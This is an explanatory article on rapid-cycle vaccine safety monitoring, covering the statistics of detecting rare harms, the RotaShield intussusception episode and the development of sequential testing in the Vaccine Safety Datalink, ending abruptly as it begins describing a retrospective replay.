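# Rapid-cycle vaccine safety monitoring after mass rollouts, from RotaShield to COVID-19 myocarditis

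## Why rare vaccine harms appear only after a rollout

Vaccine safety monitoring is the collection and analysis of health data after a vaccine enters general use, mainly to find harms too rare to show up in clinical trials. In rapid-cycle monitoring, analysts repeat the same test every week or so as new medical records arrive, so that they can warn of a possible harm while the vaccination programme is still running. In a well-known early case in 1999, US health agencies linked RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus diarrhoea in infants, to intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into another. In 2021 several countries found myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young people who had received mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. AI developers now release systems to millions of people after testing on a far smaller scale, which raises the question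 of whether anyone would notice a rare harm from such a system as quickly.

### What a trial can rule out

Phase III trials, the last and largest before licensing, enrol from 1,000 to 50,000 people or more, according to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Monitoring Vaccine Safety*. The COVID-19 vaccine trials had 30,000 to 40,000 participants, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Who is Responsible for Vaccine Safety*. If half of 40,000 participants get a placebo, 20,000 get the vaccine, and a harm that affects one recipient in 100,000 will produce 0.2 cases on average. The trial then has about an 82% chance of ending without a single case.

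If none of the n people in a trial has a particular adverse event, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each person has the same risk p, the chance that none has the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is just under 3. A risk above 3/n would produce at least one case in more than 95 of 100 such trials, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons whose patients had had no adverse events, for any series of more than 30 patients.

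For 20,000 vaccinated people, the limit is 15 per 100,000, fifteen times the rate of the harm in the example. Lowering the limit to 1 per 100,000 would require 300,000 vaccinated people with no cases among them.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, which is easy to mistake for an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, gave the example of a dye used in X-ray imaging. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and a new one had caused none in 167. Under the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's, though nothing in the data suggests that it is. Winkler and colleagues preferred to start with a distribution of plausible risks centred on the old dye's and update it with the results from the 167 patients. This gave a best estimate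 of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%. The reliability of these figures depends on how well the old product predicts the new one, and a new vaccine may harm people in a way that its predecessors did not.

A harm is harder to detect in a trial when it also occurs in unvaccinated people, because a few cases prove little and the two arms must differ by more than chance would explain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has estimated that a two-arm trial needs 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a one-in-1,000 event. The number needed grows in proportion to the event's rarity, so detecting a doubling of a one-in-100,000 event would take about five million people.

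Companies have seldom sized trials to detect such rare harms. Black (2015), in *Beyond efficacy*, recalled that large vaccine trials were once sized to test whether the vaccine worked, with safety a secondary concern. After RotaShield, GSK and Merck sized the trials of their own rotavirus vaccines to look for intussusception, with more than 35,000 vaccinated infants. They could do this because they knew which harm to look for. Trials also exclude some of the people who will later receive the vaccine, and enrolling more participants does not make up for their absence.

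### Reports and records

Once ten million people have received a vaccine, a one-in-100,000 harm will have affected about a hundred of them. Health agencies then have to connect the cases, which they can do in two ways.

Passive surveillance collects the reports that doctors, patients or manufacturers choose, or are required, to send in. It does not count how many people received the vaccine. The US passive system is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run together. Anyone may report any illness after any vaccine, so VAERS can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to look for. In its guide to active surveillance, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2017) called passive reporting the cornerstone of vaccine safety work, but noted that many cases go unreported and that the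 reports alone cannot provide a reliable rate or a measure of how strongly vaccine and illness are linked.

Publicity can instead increase reporting. As countries prepared mass vaccination against pandemic influenza, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009) warned in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* that one reported case could set off a run of similar reports within days. The balance between missing reports and those prompted by publicity is hard to know. In *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, a review by vaccine manufacturers' staff, Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) described how companies reran their COVID-19 calculations assuming that only half, or only a quarter, of cases had been reported to them. If only a quarter of cases are reported, even a vaccine that doubles the risk of an illness will generate only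 half as many reports as the number of cases expected without it.

Active surveillance searches the records of a defined population for a chosen outcome, so it counts both the cases and the people vaccinated. (CIOMS uses the term more broadly, for any system in which an agency regularly solicits reports.) The main US example is the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which links vaccination and medical records in a group of health plans. Such systems cover far fewer people than VAERS, their data arrive late, and diagnosis codes can be wrong. Black and colleagues cited a review of hospital records from 1992 to 1994 that were coded as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Reviewers who read the charts confirmed 14% as definite cases and rejected 31%.

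### The cases that would have happened anyway

In 2006 Israel interrupted an influenza vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of their injections. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. Later analysis, which Black and colleagues summarised, put the death rate among such patients at more than one per 1,000 per week. At that rate, about 20 people would have died within a day of vaccination by coincidence alone.

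Avoiding that mistake requires two figures. The background rate is how often the outcome occurs in similar people without the vaccine. The risk window is the stretch of days after a dose in which a harm caused by the vaccine would be expected to appear. It depends on the outcome: Scottish researchers, in *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, used days 1 to 28 for most conditions but days 0 to 6 for seizures, which tend to come on fast. Together with the number of doses, these figures give the expected count, the number of cases that the background rate alone would produce in the window:

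expected count = doses × background rate × length of risk window

Black and colleagues used a UK Guillain-Barré rate of 1.87 cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year). At that rate, ten million vaccinated people would have 21.5 cases in a six-week window even if the vaccine caused none.

Suppose that doctors have given 100,000 doses of a vaccine, that the outcome has a background rate of 50 per 100,000 person-years, and that the risk window is one week. The expected count is 100,000 × 50/100,000 × 7/365 = 0.96, or about one case. If three cases occur, the rate ratio (the rate in the risk window divided by the rate in the comparator) is about 3. The excess risk (the additional cases per dose beyond the expected count) is about two per 100,000 doses. But even if the vaccine caused no harm, chance would produce three or more cases about 7% of the time.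 Three cases might still be a signal, meaning a finding that calls for investigation. Analysts can repeat a sequential test as data arrive without inflating the chance of a false alarm. In such a test, a signal occurs when the test statistic crosses a threshold they set in advance.

The comparator is the group or period that supplies the rate for comparison. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 near-real-time vaccine studies for Pfizer. Of these, 78% used historical rates and 44% used people followed over the same period as the vaccinated; some used both. Historical rates are available from the first day, but they have to fit the people vaccinated. In Finnish hospital data, the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome ranged from 0.18 per 100,000 person-years in boys to 10.13 in men aged 65 and over. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events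 during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) expected 7.71 cases, while Black and colleagues had expected 21.5 for the same number of people in the UK.

A poor fit produces many false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, a 2021 experiment on large health databases, tested historical comparisons on outcomes that vaccines do not cause and on artificial harms with rate ratios of 1.5 to 4. The comparisons missed at most 20% of the artificial harms but raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the unrelated outcomes, depending on the analysis. Adjusting for age and sex helped somewhat. A statistical correction brought false alarms down to the intended rate, but the comparisons then missed more of the artificial harms.

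### How many doses it takes to see an excess

Even with a perfect comparator, the number of cases varies by chance. Let b be the expected cases per dose and e the excess risk per dose. After N doses the background yields bN cases on average, with a standard deviation of about √(bN), the usual result for counts of rare independent events. The vaccine adds eN cases. For the excess to stand z standard deviations clear of the background, eN must reach z√(bN), which gives

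doses needed ≈ z²b/e²

Because e is squared in this formula, an excess half as large takes four times as many doses to detect. In the invented case, b is 9.6 per million doses. With z set at 3, a level that chance alone reaches about once in 740 tests, detecting an excess of one per million doses takes about 86 million doses. By then analysts would expect 827 background cases and would see about 86 more. The excess would have only an even chance of clearing the threshold at that point, because the average result falls right on it. Raising that chance to 80% takes over 140 million doses.

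The formula holds only when the excess risk, e, is small compared with the background rate, b. For an excess of one case per 10,000 doses, it gives about 8,600 doses. By then the expected background count is 0.08, and the vaccine has caused, on average, less than one case. Counts that low do not follow the bell curve that the three-standard-deviation threshold assumes. A single case would pass the threshold, and the background alone would produce one about 8% of the time. Detecting a large excess therefore requires waiting for a handful of cases. At 40,000 doses, the vaccine has caused about four cases, compared with 0.4 expected from the background, and chance alone would produce four or more less than once in a thousand tries.

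| Excess risk | Rate ratio | Doses needed | Background cases | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million doses | 1.1 | about 86 million | 827 | 86 |
| 1 per 100,000 doses | 2.0 | roughly 0.9 million | 8 | 9 |
| 1 per 10,000 doses | 11.4 | about 40,000 (from the case count) | 0.4 | 4 |

These figures assume that everyone faces the same risk, which is often untrue. Suppose the excess of one per 10,000 affects only a group that receives 5% of the doses. Averaged over all doses, the excess is five per million, so analysts would need about 3.5 million doses according to the formula. If they examine the group separately, they need only its first 40,000 doses, which it will have received by the time the campaign has given 800,000 in total.

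Splitting the data into more groups and outcomes creates more chances of a false alarm. Serradell and colleagues reported that some manufacturers were making about 300 comparisons of observed with expected cases for each monthly report in early 2021, and more than 600 by late 2023. Some of the observed-to-expected ratios were high, but further assessment confirmed none of those as a harm of the vaccine. The reviewers worked for companies that had to make these comparisons and wanted to make fewer, though they did find the comparisons useful for examining a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere.

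### Dates, delays and doses at action

Four dates make it possible to compare episodes. The first is when the vaccine was first given outside trials. The second is the first warning, when a doctor, health agency or monitoring system flagged the possible harm. The third is statistical confirmation, when an analysis with a comparator showed an excess of cases. The fourth is official action, when a regulator or public health agency first changed its advice or the label.

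The harm done by a delay depends on how many doses are given during it, as well as how long it lasts. If eight weeks pass between first dose and official action, a programme giving 50,000 doses a week will have given 400,000, and one giving ten million a week will have given 80 million. Multiplying this total, the doses at action, by the excess risk per dose gives the approximate number of people harmed before the advice changed, including those whose symptoms have yet to appear. The total is sometimes itself an estimate. Moderna's *Global Safety Assessment of Adverse Events of Special Interest* estimated the doses given of its COVID-19 vaccine as 58% of doses distributed.

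Several delays separate a dose from official action. Onset delay, from the dose to the first symptoms, is biological, so no agency can shorten it. Diagnosis delay lasts until a doctor identifies the condition, which may take longer if nobody is looking for it. Reporting delay runs from the diagnosis until the case reaches the people who analyse it. Reports in a passive system may pass through local and national offices first, while the claims and records used in an active system take time to become complete. Gandhi and colleagues noted that VSD studies have waited 12 weeks for nearly complete data, but that during the pandemic researchers estimated the missing share from past patterns so they could start sooner.

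Analysis delay includes the time spent waiting for enough doses, reviewing medical charts and doing the calculation. Fixed reporting schedules can lengthen it. European regulators required monthly safety reports from COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers. Each report typically covered data up to the last day of the month and was due on the 15th of the next, so a case a company logged on the first of a month could take six weeks to appear in a monthly report. Decision delay is the time between a finding and a change in advice, while officials judge whether the excess is real and whether it outweighs the vaccine's protection. Vaccination usually continues during this time, so the number of doses given before the advice changes keeps rising.

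## RotaShield and intussusception, 1998 to 2002

In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines before RotaShield was licensed, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The rate was 2.3 times as high among the vaccinated infants, but six cases are too few to show much. Vaccinated infants made up 68% of the participants, so even if the vaccines had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would occur among them about 39% of the time.

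The timing of the five cases was ambiguous. Three began within about a week of a dose, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (July 1999). But all five followed a second or third dose, and investigators later confirmed that the vaccine caused intussusception mainly after the first. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so trials of this size would be expected to produce about one. Most of the five may therefore have been coincidental, which would mean the trials identified a real risk partly by luck.

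The hint led to some precautions. Wyeth, the manufacturer, listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible adverse reaction. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on vaccine recommendations, asked for monitoring after licensing. VAERS also had a search term for intussusception ready, according to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The licence required Wyeth to fund a safety study at Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan.

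### Ten months from licence to suspension

The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998, and ACIP recommended it for infants at two, four and six months of age. CDC's 2004 *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* gives the year of licensing as 1999, which is a misprint, since the vaccine was suspended six weeks before that date. VAERS received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports for all other vaccines combined.

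According to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001), the CDC began investigating on 27 May, after the ninth report. It alerted ACIP on 17 June. By early July there were 15 reports. Eight of the infants had needed surgery, including one who lost 18 cm of bowel, but all 15 recovered. In a press release dated 15 July, the CDC (1999) advised doctors and parents to postpone vaccination until at least November, and published its evidence the next day. Wyeth suspended distribution on 16 July, according to a notice from the FDA (1999).

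The advice published on 16 July came 319 days after the vaccine was licensed but only 50 days after the investigation began. Most of the delay was spent waiting for reports to accumulate.

The number of doses given before action was taken is less certain than the dates. Wyeth had distributed about 1.8 million doses by 1 June and estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million of them. Vaccination continued for another six weeks, so on Wyeth's figures the total was above 1.5 million. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002), a summary of a September 2001 workshop, put the total at only about one million. An editorial excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Rotavirus Vaccination and Intussusception* (2011) said that more than 500,000 children had been vaccinated. Each child could receive up to three doses, so that figure is compatible with either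 total.

### Eleven cases against an expected fourteen to sixteen

To judge the VAERS reports, the CDC needed an expected count. It took its background rate from New York hospital records for 1991 to 1997, which showed 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. For the week after each dose, this gives:

1,500,000 × 51/100,000 × 7/365 ≈ 14.7 cases

The background rate had a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 48 to 54. Putting those limits into the formula gives the CDC's published range of 14 to 16. Of the reported infants, 14 had received their dose before 1 June, and 11 of those had fallen ill within a week, so this comparison showed no excess.

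The expected count was uncertain. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of 18 to 56 per 100,000 infant-years for the US background rate, which would put the expected count between 5 and 16. With one million doses instead of 1.5 million, the New York rate gives an expected count of about 10. That rate is also an average over the first year of life, while intussusception is most common between three and nine months, so the rate was probably too high for the two-month-olds due a first dose.

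The timing of the cases worried the CDC. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, all of them between the third and seventh days. Doctors are more likely to report an illness that begins days after a vaccination than one that begins months after, so reporting habits could explain some of this clustering.

They do less to explain why 13 of the 15 cases followed a first dose. At Kaiser, first doses made up at most 59% of all doses. If that share held nationally and a case was equally likely after any dose, the chance of 13 or more of the 15 following a first dose would be only about 2%. Coincidental cases should also have been more likely after later doses, because infants receive those at the ages when intussusception is most common.

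### Kaiser and Minnesota

The CDC then asked Kaiser for its data. Kaiser had given 16,627 doses to 9,802 infants between 1 December 1998 and 10 June 1999. Staff searched hospital diagnoses and records of barium enemas, which doctors use to diagnose and treat intussusception, and found nine cases. Three were in vaccinated infants, who fell ill 3, 15 and 58 days after a dose.

| Period after vaccination | Cases per 100,000 infant-years | Rate ratio, adjusted for age | 95% confidence interval | p |
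|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | 125 | 1.9 | 0.5 to 7.7 | 0.39 |
| First three weeks | 219 | 3.7 | 0.7 to 19 | 0.12 |
| First week | 314 | 5.7 | 0.7 to 50 | 0.11 |

The comparison group was never-vaccinated infants, whose rate was 45 per 100,000 infant-years. The rate ratio rises as the window narrows, as expected if the vaccine causes harm soon after a dose. But the first-week figure of 5.7 is based on one infant. At the background rate, 0.14 cases would be expected in that week, and chance alone would produce at least one about 13% of the time. The study was also too small to rule out a risk. If RotaShield caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, Kaiser would have had about one extra case on average, and a 37% chance of having no extra cases.

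Kaiser had given fewer than half of the roughly 40,000 doses needed to detect an excess of that size. Providers nationwide had given far more, but nobody was counting the intussusception cases that followed most of those doses. Researchers later reanalyzed RotaShield's data to find out how much sooner weekly testing would have raised a signal.

Minnesota had more doses than Kaiser, but the number given was an estimate. Its health department found 18 infants with confirmed intussusception, of whom five had received RotaShield. Those five fell ill 6, 6, 7, 10 and 14 days after a dose. Four of them needed surgery, compared with 5 of the 13 unvaccinated infants. Wyeth had distributed 62,916 doses in the state. Assuming doctors gave 85% of them, the first-week rate was 292 per 100,000 infant-years, close to Kaiser's 314.

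At the New York background rate, Minnesota would have had about half a case in the first-week window, and the probability of three or more by chance is about 2%. That looks stronger than the Kaiser result, but it depends on an assumed number of doses and a background rate from another state. With one case fewer, the probability rises to 10%, and all three cases occurred in the last two days of the window. Of the five cases overall, two followed the first dose, two the second and one the third, so they did not cluster after the first dose.

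The three sources were not entirely independent either. One of the 15 VAERS reports had come from active surveillance. Three of the four Californian infants in VAERS fell ill 3, 14 and 59 days after a dose, nearly the same intervals as in the Kaiser cases, so some of them may be the same children. The agreement between Kaiser and VAERS was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

None of the 15 VAERS reports came from Minnesota. When the state's health department searched for cases, it found five in vaccinated infants, so VAERS was clearly missing many cases.

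### One count, two descriptions

The CDC has described the same reports in two ways because some cases went unreported. In its 1999 report, it compared the first-week cases in VAERS with the 14 to 16 expected and called them "in the expected range", but warned that the true number might be substantially greater. In the 2004 account, it considered all 15 reports and called them more than expected after allowing for under-reporting.

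By 2004 the CDC had an estimate of the under-reporting from a capture-recapture study, which uses the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many each has missed. The study found that VAERS received 47% of cases. If about half of all cases reach VAERS, the 14.7 expected cases should produce about 7 reports, so 11 is an excess. The excess is not decisive, because chance alone would produce 11 or more reports about 12% of the time. The 2004 wording is defensible but makes the July 1999 count sound more conclusive than it was.

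VAERS was in fact missing well over half of the cases in July. By the end of 1999 it had received 112 reports of infants who fell ill before 15 August, most of them sent in after the suspension. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001), a summary of a January 2000 workshop, reports 60 infants who fell ill within a week of a dose, compared with the 12 known in early July. Publicity probably prompted reports of some coincidental cases, but 60 is far above any of the expected counts.

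The CDC had none of these later figures when it acted. In its 1999 report, it acknowledged that neither the VAERS reports nor the two studies were conclusive, but said it was concerned because the three sources were consistent. Better data were due within several months, and a pause until November would leave few infants exposed to the virus because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

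### The confirming studies

Confirmation took about three more months. Wyeth withdrew all lots of the vaccine on 15 October 1999. A week later ACIP reviewed the new data, concluded that intussusception was significantly more frequent in the first one to two weeks after vaccination, and ended its recommendation, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*.

The larger of the two main studies, by Murphy and colleagues, was a case-control study in 19 states that had received 80% of the distributed vaccine. It compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 matched infants who had not, on whether and how recently they had received RotaShield. Three to seven days after a first dose, infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception as unvaccinated infants (confidence interval 12.6 to 110). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a very large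 effect. The risk also rose after the second dose, but by less.

Piotr Kramarz of the CDC and colleagues ran a cohort study, which starts with a defined population and counts who falls ill. They used the records of 463,277 children in ten managed-care organisations, including the Kaiser plans in the VSD. Of these children, 56,253 had received RotaShield. In the same window after the first dose, their risk of intussusception was 30 times that of unvaccinated infants (8.8 to 105). Diagnosis codes initially produced 67 possible cases, but chart review confirmed only 60% of them.

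A case-control study can mislead if the comparison infants differ from the sick ones in their chances of vaccination, and a cohort study of this kind can mislead if its records are incomplete or inaccurate. These two errors are unlikely to both produce a spike on the same five days after the same dose.

A 30-fold increase is compatible with a risk of one in 10,000 because the risk window is short and the condition is rare. At the New York background rate, about seven infants per million develop intussusception in any five-day period. Multiplying by 30 gives about 210 per million, or roughly one extra case per 5,000 infants. Kramarz's own estimate was lower, at one per 11,073. Murphy noted that infants from better-off families were more likely to have received the vaccine and had a lower baseline risk of intussusception, so the same relative increase would cause fewer cases among them.

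### How many infants the vaccine harmed

The expert panel at the 2001 workshop settled on an excess risk of about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. Converting this risk into a number of cases requires knowing how many infants were vaccinated, which the CDC says is not known exactly.

A national survey found that 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine, or about 490,000 in a yearly birth cohort of 3.8 million. Alternatively, Kaiser's infants had received an average of 1.7 doses each, and at that ratio Wyeth's 1.5 million doses would have gone to about 880,000 infants. At one extra case per 10,000 infants, RotaShield caused about 50 to 90 cases. The panel's full range of risk estimates gives 40 to 180.

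The VAERS reports give a rough check. Subtracting 10 to 15 coincidental cases from the 60 first-week reports leaves an excess of 45 to 50. If VAERS received 47% of first-week cases, the excess was about 115. That estimate is probably too high, because doctors tend to report early cases more completely than late ones.

Of the 60 infants, 32 had surgery, seven lost part of their bowel and one died.

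### The dispute over the size of the risk

At the 2001 workshop, researchers who had studied hospital admissions argued that the CDC had overestimated the danger. If RotaShield caused intussusception, admissions for it should have risen after the vaccine's introduction. Admissions in New York did not rise appreciably. Lone Simonsen and colleagues at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found a rise of 1% in ten states, or 4% when they allowed for an earlier downward trend.

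| Analysis | Data | Vaccinated infants per extra case |
|---|---|---|
| First CDC estimate | Early data | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Murphy and colleagues | Case-control study and case series, 19 states | 4,670 to 9,474 |
| Kramarz and colleagues | Cohort, ten managed-care organisations | 11,073 |
| NIH, first analysis | Hospital admissions, 10 states | 66,000 to 302,000 |
| NIH, second analysis | Hospital admissions, 20 states | 13,500 to 31,500 |
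| Expert panel | Review of six studies | 5,000 to 12,000 |

The NIH estimate changed so much mainly because the two analyses used different figures for vaccine coverage. The first assumed that 28% of infants had received the vaccine, while the second used a much lower figure from the national survey. Dividing the extra admissions among fewer vaccinated infants gives a higher estimated risk per infant.

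Low coverage also explains why hospital data showed such a small increase. If 12.8% of infants receive a vaccine that causes one extra case per 10,000, that adds about 1.3 cases per 100,000 across all infants. Against a background rate of 51 per 100,000, this is an increase of 2.5%, within the 1% to 4% that the NIH group found. The hospital data therefore fit the CDC's estimate, but they would also fit a much lower one, because a change this small is hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

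Admissions are also a poor measure for other reasons. Mary Allen Staat of Children's Hospital Medical Center in Cincinnati found that as many as 40% of children with intussusception stayed less than 24 hours and so were not counted as admissions. She also found that the share admitted varied from year to year.

The NIH researchers also suggested that admissions may have stayed flat because RotaShield only brought forward cases in infants who would have had intussusception anyway. The spike after vaccination would then be real, but fewer cases in the following months would cancel it out. In the case-control data, the odds of intussusception did drop after three weeks, but Murphy attributed this to a return to the baseline rate, together with the lower underlying risk of the infants who had received the vaccine. Follow-up of the managed-care cohort found equal risk in vaccinated and unvaccinated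 infants after 21 days, which the CDC took as evidence against the NIH researchers' explanation.

That evidence was weak. Suppose the vaccine had caused about five early cases among the cohort's 56,253 vaccinated infants, and that all five infants would otherwise have developed intussusception in the next nine months. At the background rate, about 21 cases would be expected in those months, with a standard deviation between four and five, so a deficit of five would be hard to distinguish from chance. The expert panel judged that RotaShield caused intussusception, and called the idea that it only changed the timing of cases intriguing but unproven. ACIP reviewed the evidence again in February 2002 and upheld its decision to withdraw its recommendation of the vaccine.

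The debate later turned to the infants' ages. According to Genome Biology (2004), rotavirus experts at a conference in Mexico City that year asked whether the risks had been far less serious than first believed. Simonsen had reanalysed the CDC's case-control data, and published the results with Viboud and colleagues in *More on RotaShield and Intussusception* (2005). Infants aged 90 days or more had received 38% of first doses but accounted for 80% of the intussusception cases linked to a first dose. These figures imply that the risk of intussusception from a first dose was about 6.5 times as high in the older infants. If the average risk were one in 10,000, the risk would be about one in 4,750 for the older group and one in 31,000 for the younger.

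Many of the older infants had received their first dose late because the vaccine was new. Fewer infants would have started late in an established programme. Simonsen and colleagues projected one case of intussusception per 11,000 to 16,000 infants if doctors kept to the recommended ages of two, four and six months. For a two-dose schedule starting in the first month of life, they projected one per 38,000 to 59,000.

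The CDC's preliminary results seemed to contradict this. The relative increase in risk three to seven days after a first dose was 28-fold at one to two months of age, 21-fold at three to five months and 31-fold at six to eight months, with no significant difference between them. Both findings can be true, because intussusception is rare in the youngest infants and becomes more common over the following months, so the same relative increase causes more cases in older infants. The confidence intervals were also so wide (3 to 265 for the youngest group) that the analysis could have missed a real difference. The figure for the recommended schedule is still close to the panel's estimate. Only the newborn schedule gives a very different figure, and that figure is a projection for a way of using RotaShield that the US programme had never tried.

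### The cost of withdrawal elsewhere

Even in the United States, the vaccine prevented far more illness than it caused. Rotavirus hospitalized about 130 of every 10,000 American children. RotaShield prevented most severe cases in its trials, so universal vaccination would have prevented on the order of 100 hospital stays for each case of intussusception it caused.

The CDC said it gave up that benefit because intussusception is serious and doctors were thought able to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by replacing lost fluids. Rotavirus killed only 20 to 40 American children a year. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which drew on meeting transcripts and six interviews with former CDC officials and advisers, found that officials' concern for public confidence in vaccination as a whole had also significantly shaped the decision. Several unrelated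 vaccine controversies were under way at the time.

The balance of risks and benefits was very different in poorer countries. Peter and Myers put deaths from rotavirus at 452,000 a year worldwide. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) described how an American decision about a rare harm had held back efforts against diarrhoeal disease in Africa and Asia. A National Academies committee used RotaShield as a case study in regulation. It said a regulator has to weigh the harm the vaccine would do to infants if it stayed in use against the harm rotavirus would do to them whether or not it did.

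About 130 million babies are born worldwide each year. If all of them received RotaShield and faced the American risk, the vaccine would cause about 13,000 cases of intussusception. The condition kills 0.3% of affected children in rich countries but as many as 54% in some poor ones. Even if 54% of these children died, the vaccine would cause about 7,000 deaths. Preventing a tenth of rotavirus deaths would save 45,000 lives.

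ACIP warned in its withdrawal notice that the decision might not apply where rotavirus was a heavier burden, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2000 concluded that it would be unethical to stop studying rotavirus vaccines. But only the United States had licensed RotaShield, and nobody used it after the withdrawal. The large trials of the GSK and Merck vaccines did not report results until 2006, as Glass and Parashar recounted.

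Caution was also defensible abroad, because developers had tested RotaShield's safety and efficacy in Finland, Sweden, Venezuela and the United States, but not in Africa or Asia, where most rotavirus deaths occurred. Nobody knew how well it would protect infants there or how often it would cause intussusception. If the risk were ten times the American one, the same worst-case calculation would give 70,000 intussusception deaths, and the vaccine would have to prevent more than 15% of rotavirus deaths to do more good than harm.

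## How rapid cycle analysis was built, 2000 to 2006

The VSD was already running when US doctors were giving RotaShield, but nobody was checking its records for intussusception every week. Researchers used its data for slower studies. By 2006, the CDC and its partners had added weekly tests for harm.

### Counting the vaccinated and the sick

The CDC set up the VSD in 1990 with four health maintenance organisations, which provide or pay for their members' medical care. Davis, who helped build the weekly system, wrote in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013) that the VSD grew to eight plans and then ten, with more than nine million members at any one time. Each plan keeps separate files on enrolment, vaccinations, diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. A study number for each member links the files, so analysts can see whether a child vaccinated on Monday went to an emergency department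 on Friday.

The enrolment file supplies the denominator that VAERS lacks. It lists who belonged to the plan on any given day, and therefore whose illnesses the plan would have recorded. If 5,000 enrolled infants receive a vaccine and one is diagnosed with intussusception, analysts can assume that the other 4,999 did not develop it.

The records have gaps. A vaccination given outside the health plan may be missing if nobody filed an insurance claim for it. When a vaccination and an illness have the same date, the records often don't show which came first, and the order matters for immediate reactions such as anaphylaxis.

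RotaShield and Vioxx created pressure for faster answers. Vioxx was a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004, although some critics argued that its risk to the heart had been visible up to four years earlier. VSD researchers were used to building a large, detailed dataset for each question, which could take many rounds of work. For weekly monitoring, they asked each plan for only five to ten variables, such as how many people were vaccinated that week and how many of them had a given diagnosis, by age and sex.

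Plans could share these counts easily because the counts identified nobody. Medical records stayed behind each plan's firewall. A coordinating centre sent out a program, and staff at each plan ran it on their own files and sent back only the results. Davis recalled that researchers kept wanting to add details such as ethnicity or other illnesses, and that the team had to resist because every addition made the weekly deliveries slower and more expensive.

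### Why weekly testing produces false alarms

A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if analysts run it once. If they run it every week on the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test.

If analysts test for an excess of cases every time the records change, the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing. A single case is significant until the expected count passes 0.05, and coincidence will have produced one by then about 5% of the time. If no case has appeared, testing continues, and two cases are significant until the expected count passes 0.36, then three until it passes 0.82. The chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 11% by the time one case is expected, and nearly 19% by the time five are. Analysts who monitored ten harmless outcomes to that point would get about two false alarms.

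The VSD team could have avoided the problem by testing only once, at the end, but by then doctors would have given all the doses. The team needed a test that accounted for repeated looks at the data.

They chose the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald had published in 1945 and which manufacturers used to monitor production. Margarette Kolczak proposed sequential methods for vaccine safety and adapted them for the VSD, according to Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*. Before monitoring begins, analysts choose a rate ratio, r, that they want to be able to detect. Each week they compare how probable the data are if the rate ratio is r with how probable they are if it is 1. For c observed cases and m expected cases, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is

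log-likelihood ratio = c ln r − (r − 1)m

When r is 2, each observed case adds 0.69 to the total and each expected case subtracts 1. Analysts declare a signal if the total reaches an upper limit. If it falls to a lower limit, they stop and conclude that there is no excess of that size. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real excess, Wald's limits are about 2.77 and −1.56.

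The upper limit works however often analysts look. If the vaccine has no effect, the likelihood ratio starts at 1, never becomes negative, and on average neither rises nor falls from one look to the next. A quantity like that can reach 20 in at most one history out of 20. (Wald's 2.77 is the logarithm of 16. The limit can be a little below 20 because some runs end early at the lower limit.)

### Replaying RotaShield and whooping cough vaccines

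In 2002 and 2003 Davis and colleagues tried the method on old VSD records, analysing them week by week as if the data were just arriving. They published the results as *Active surveillance of vaccine safety* in *Epidemiology* in 2005. The method flagged RotaShield after 2,589 doses.

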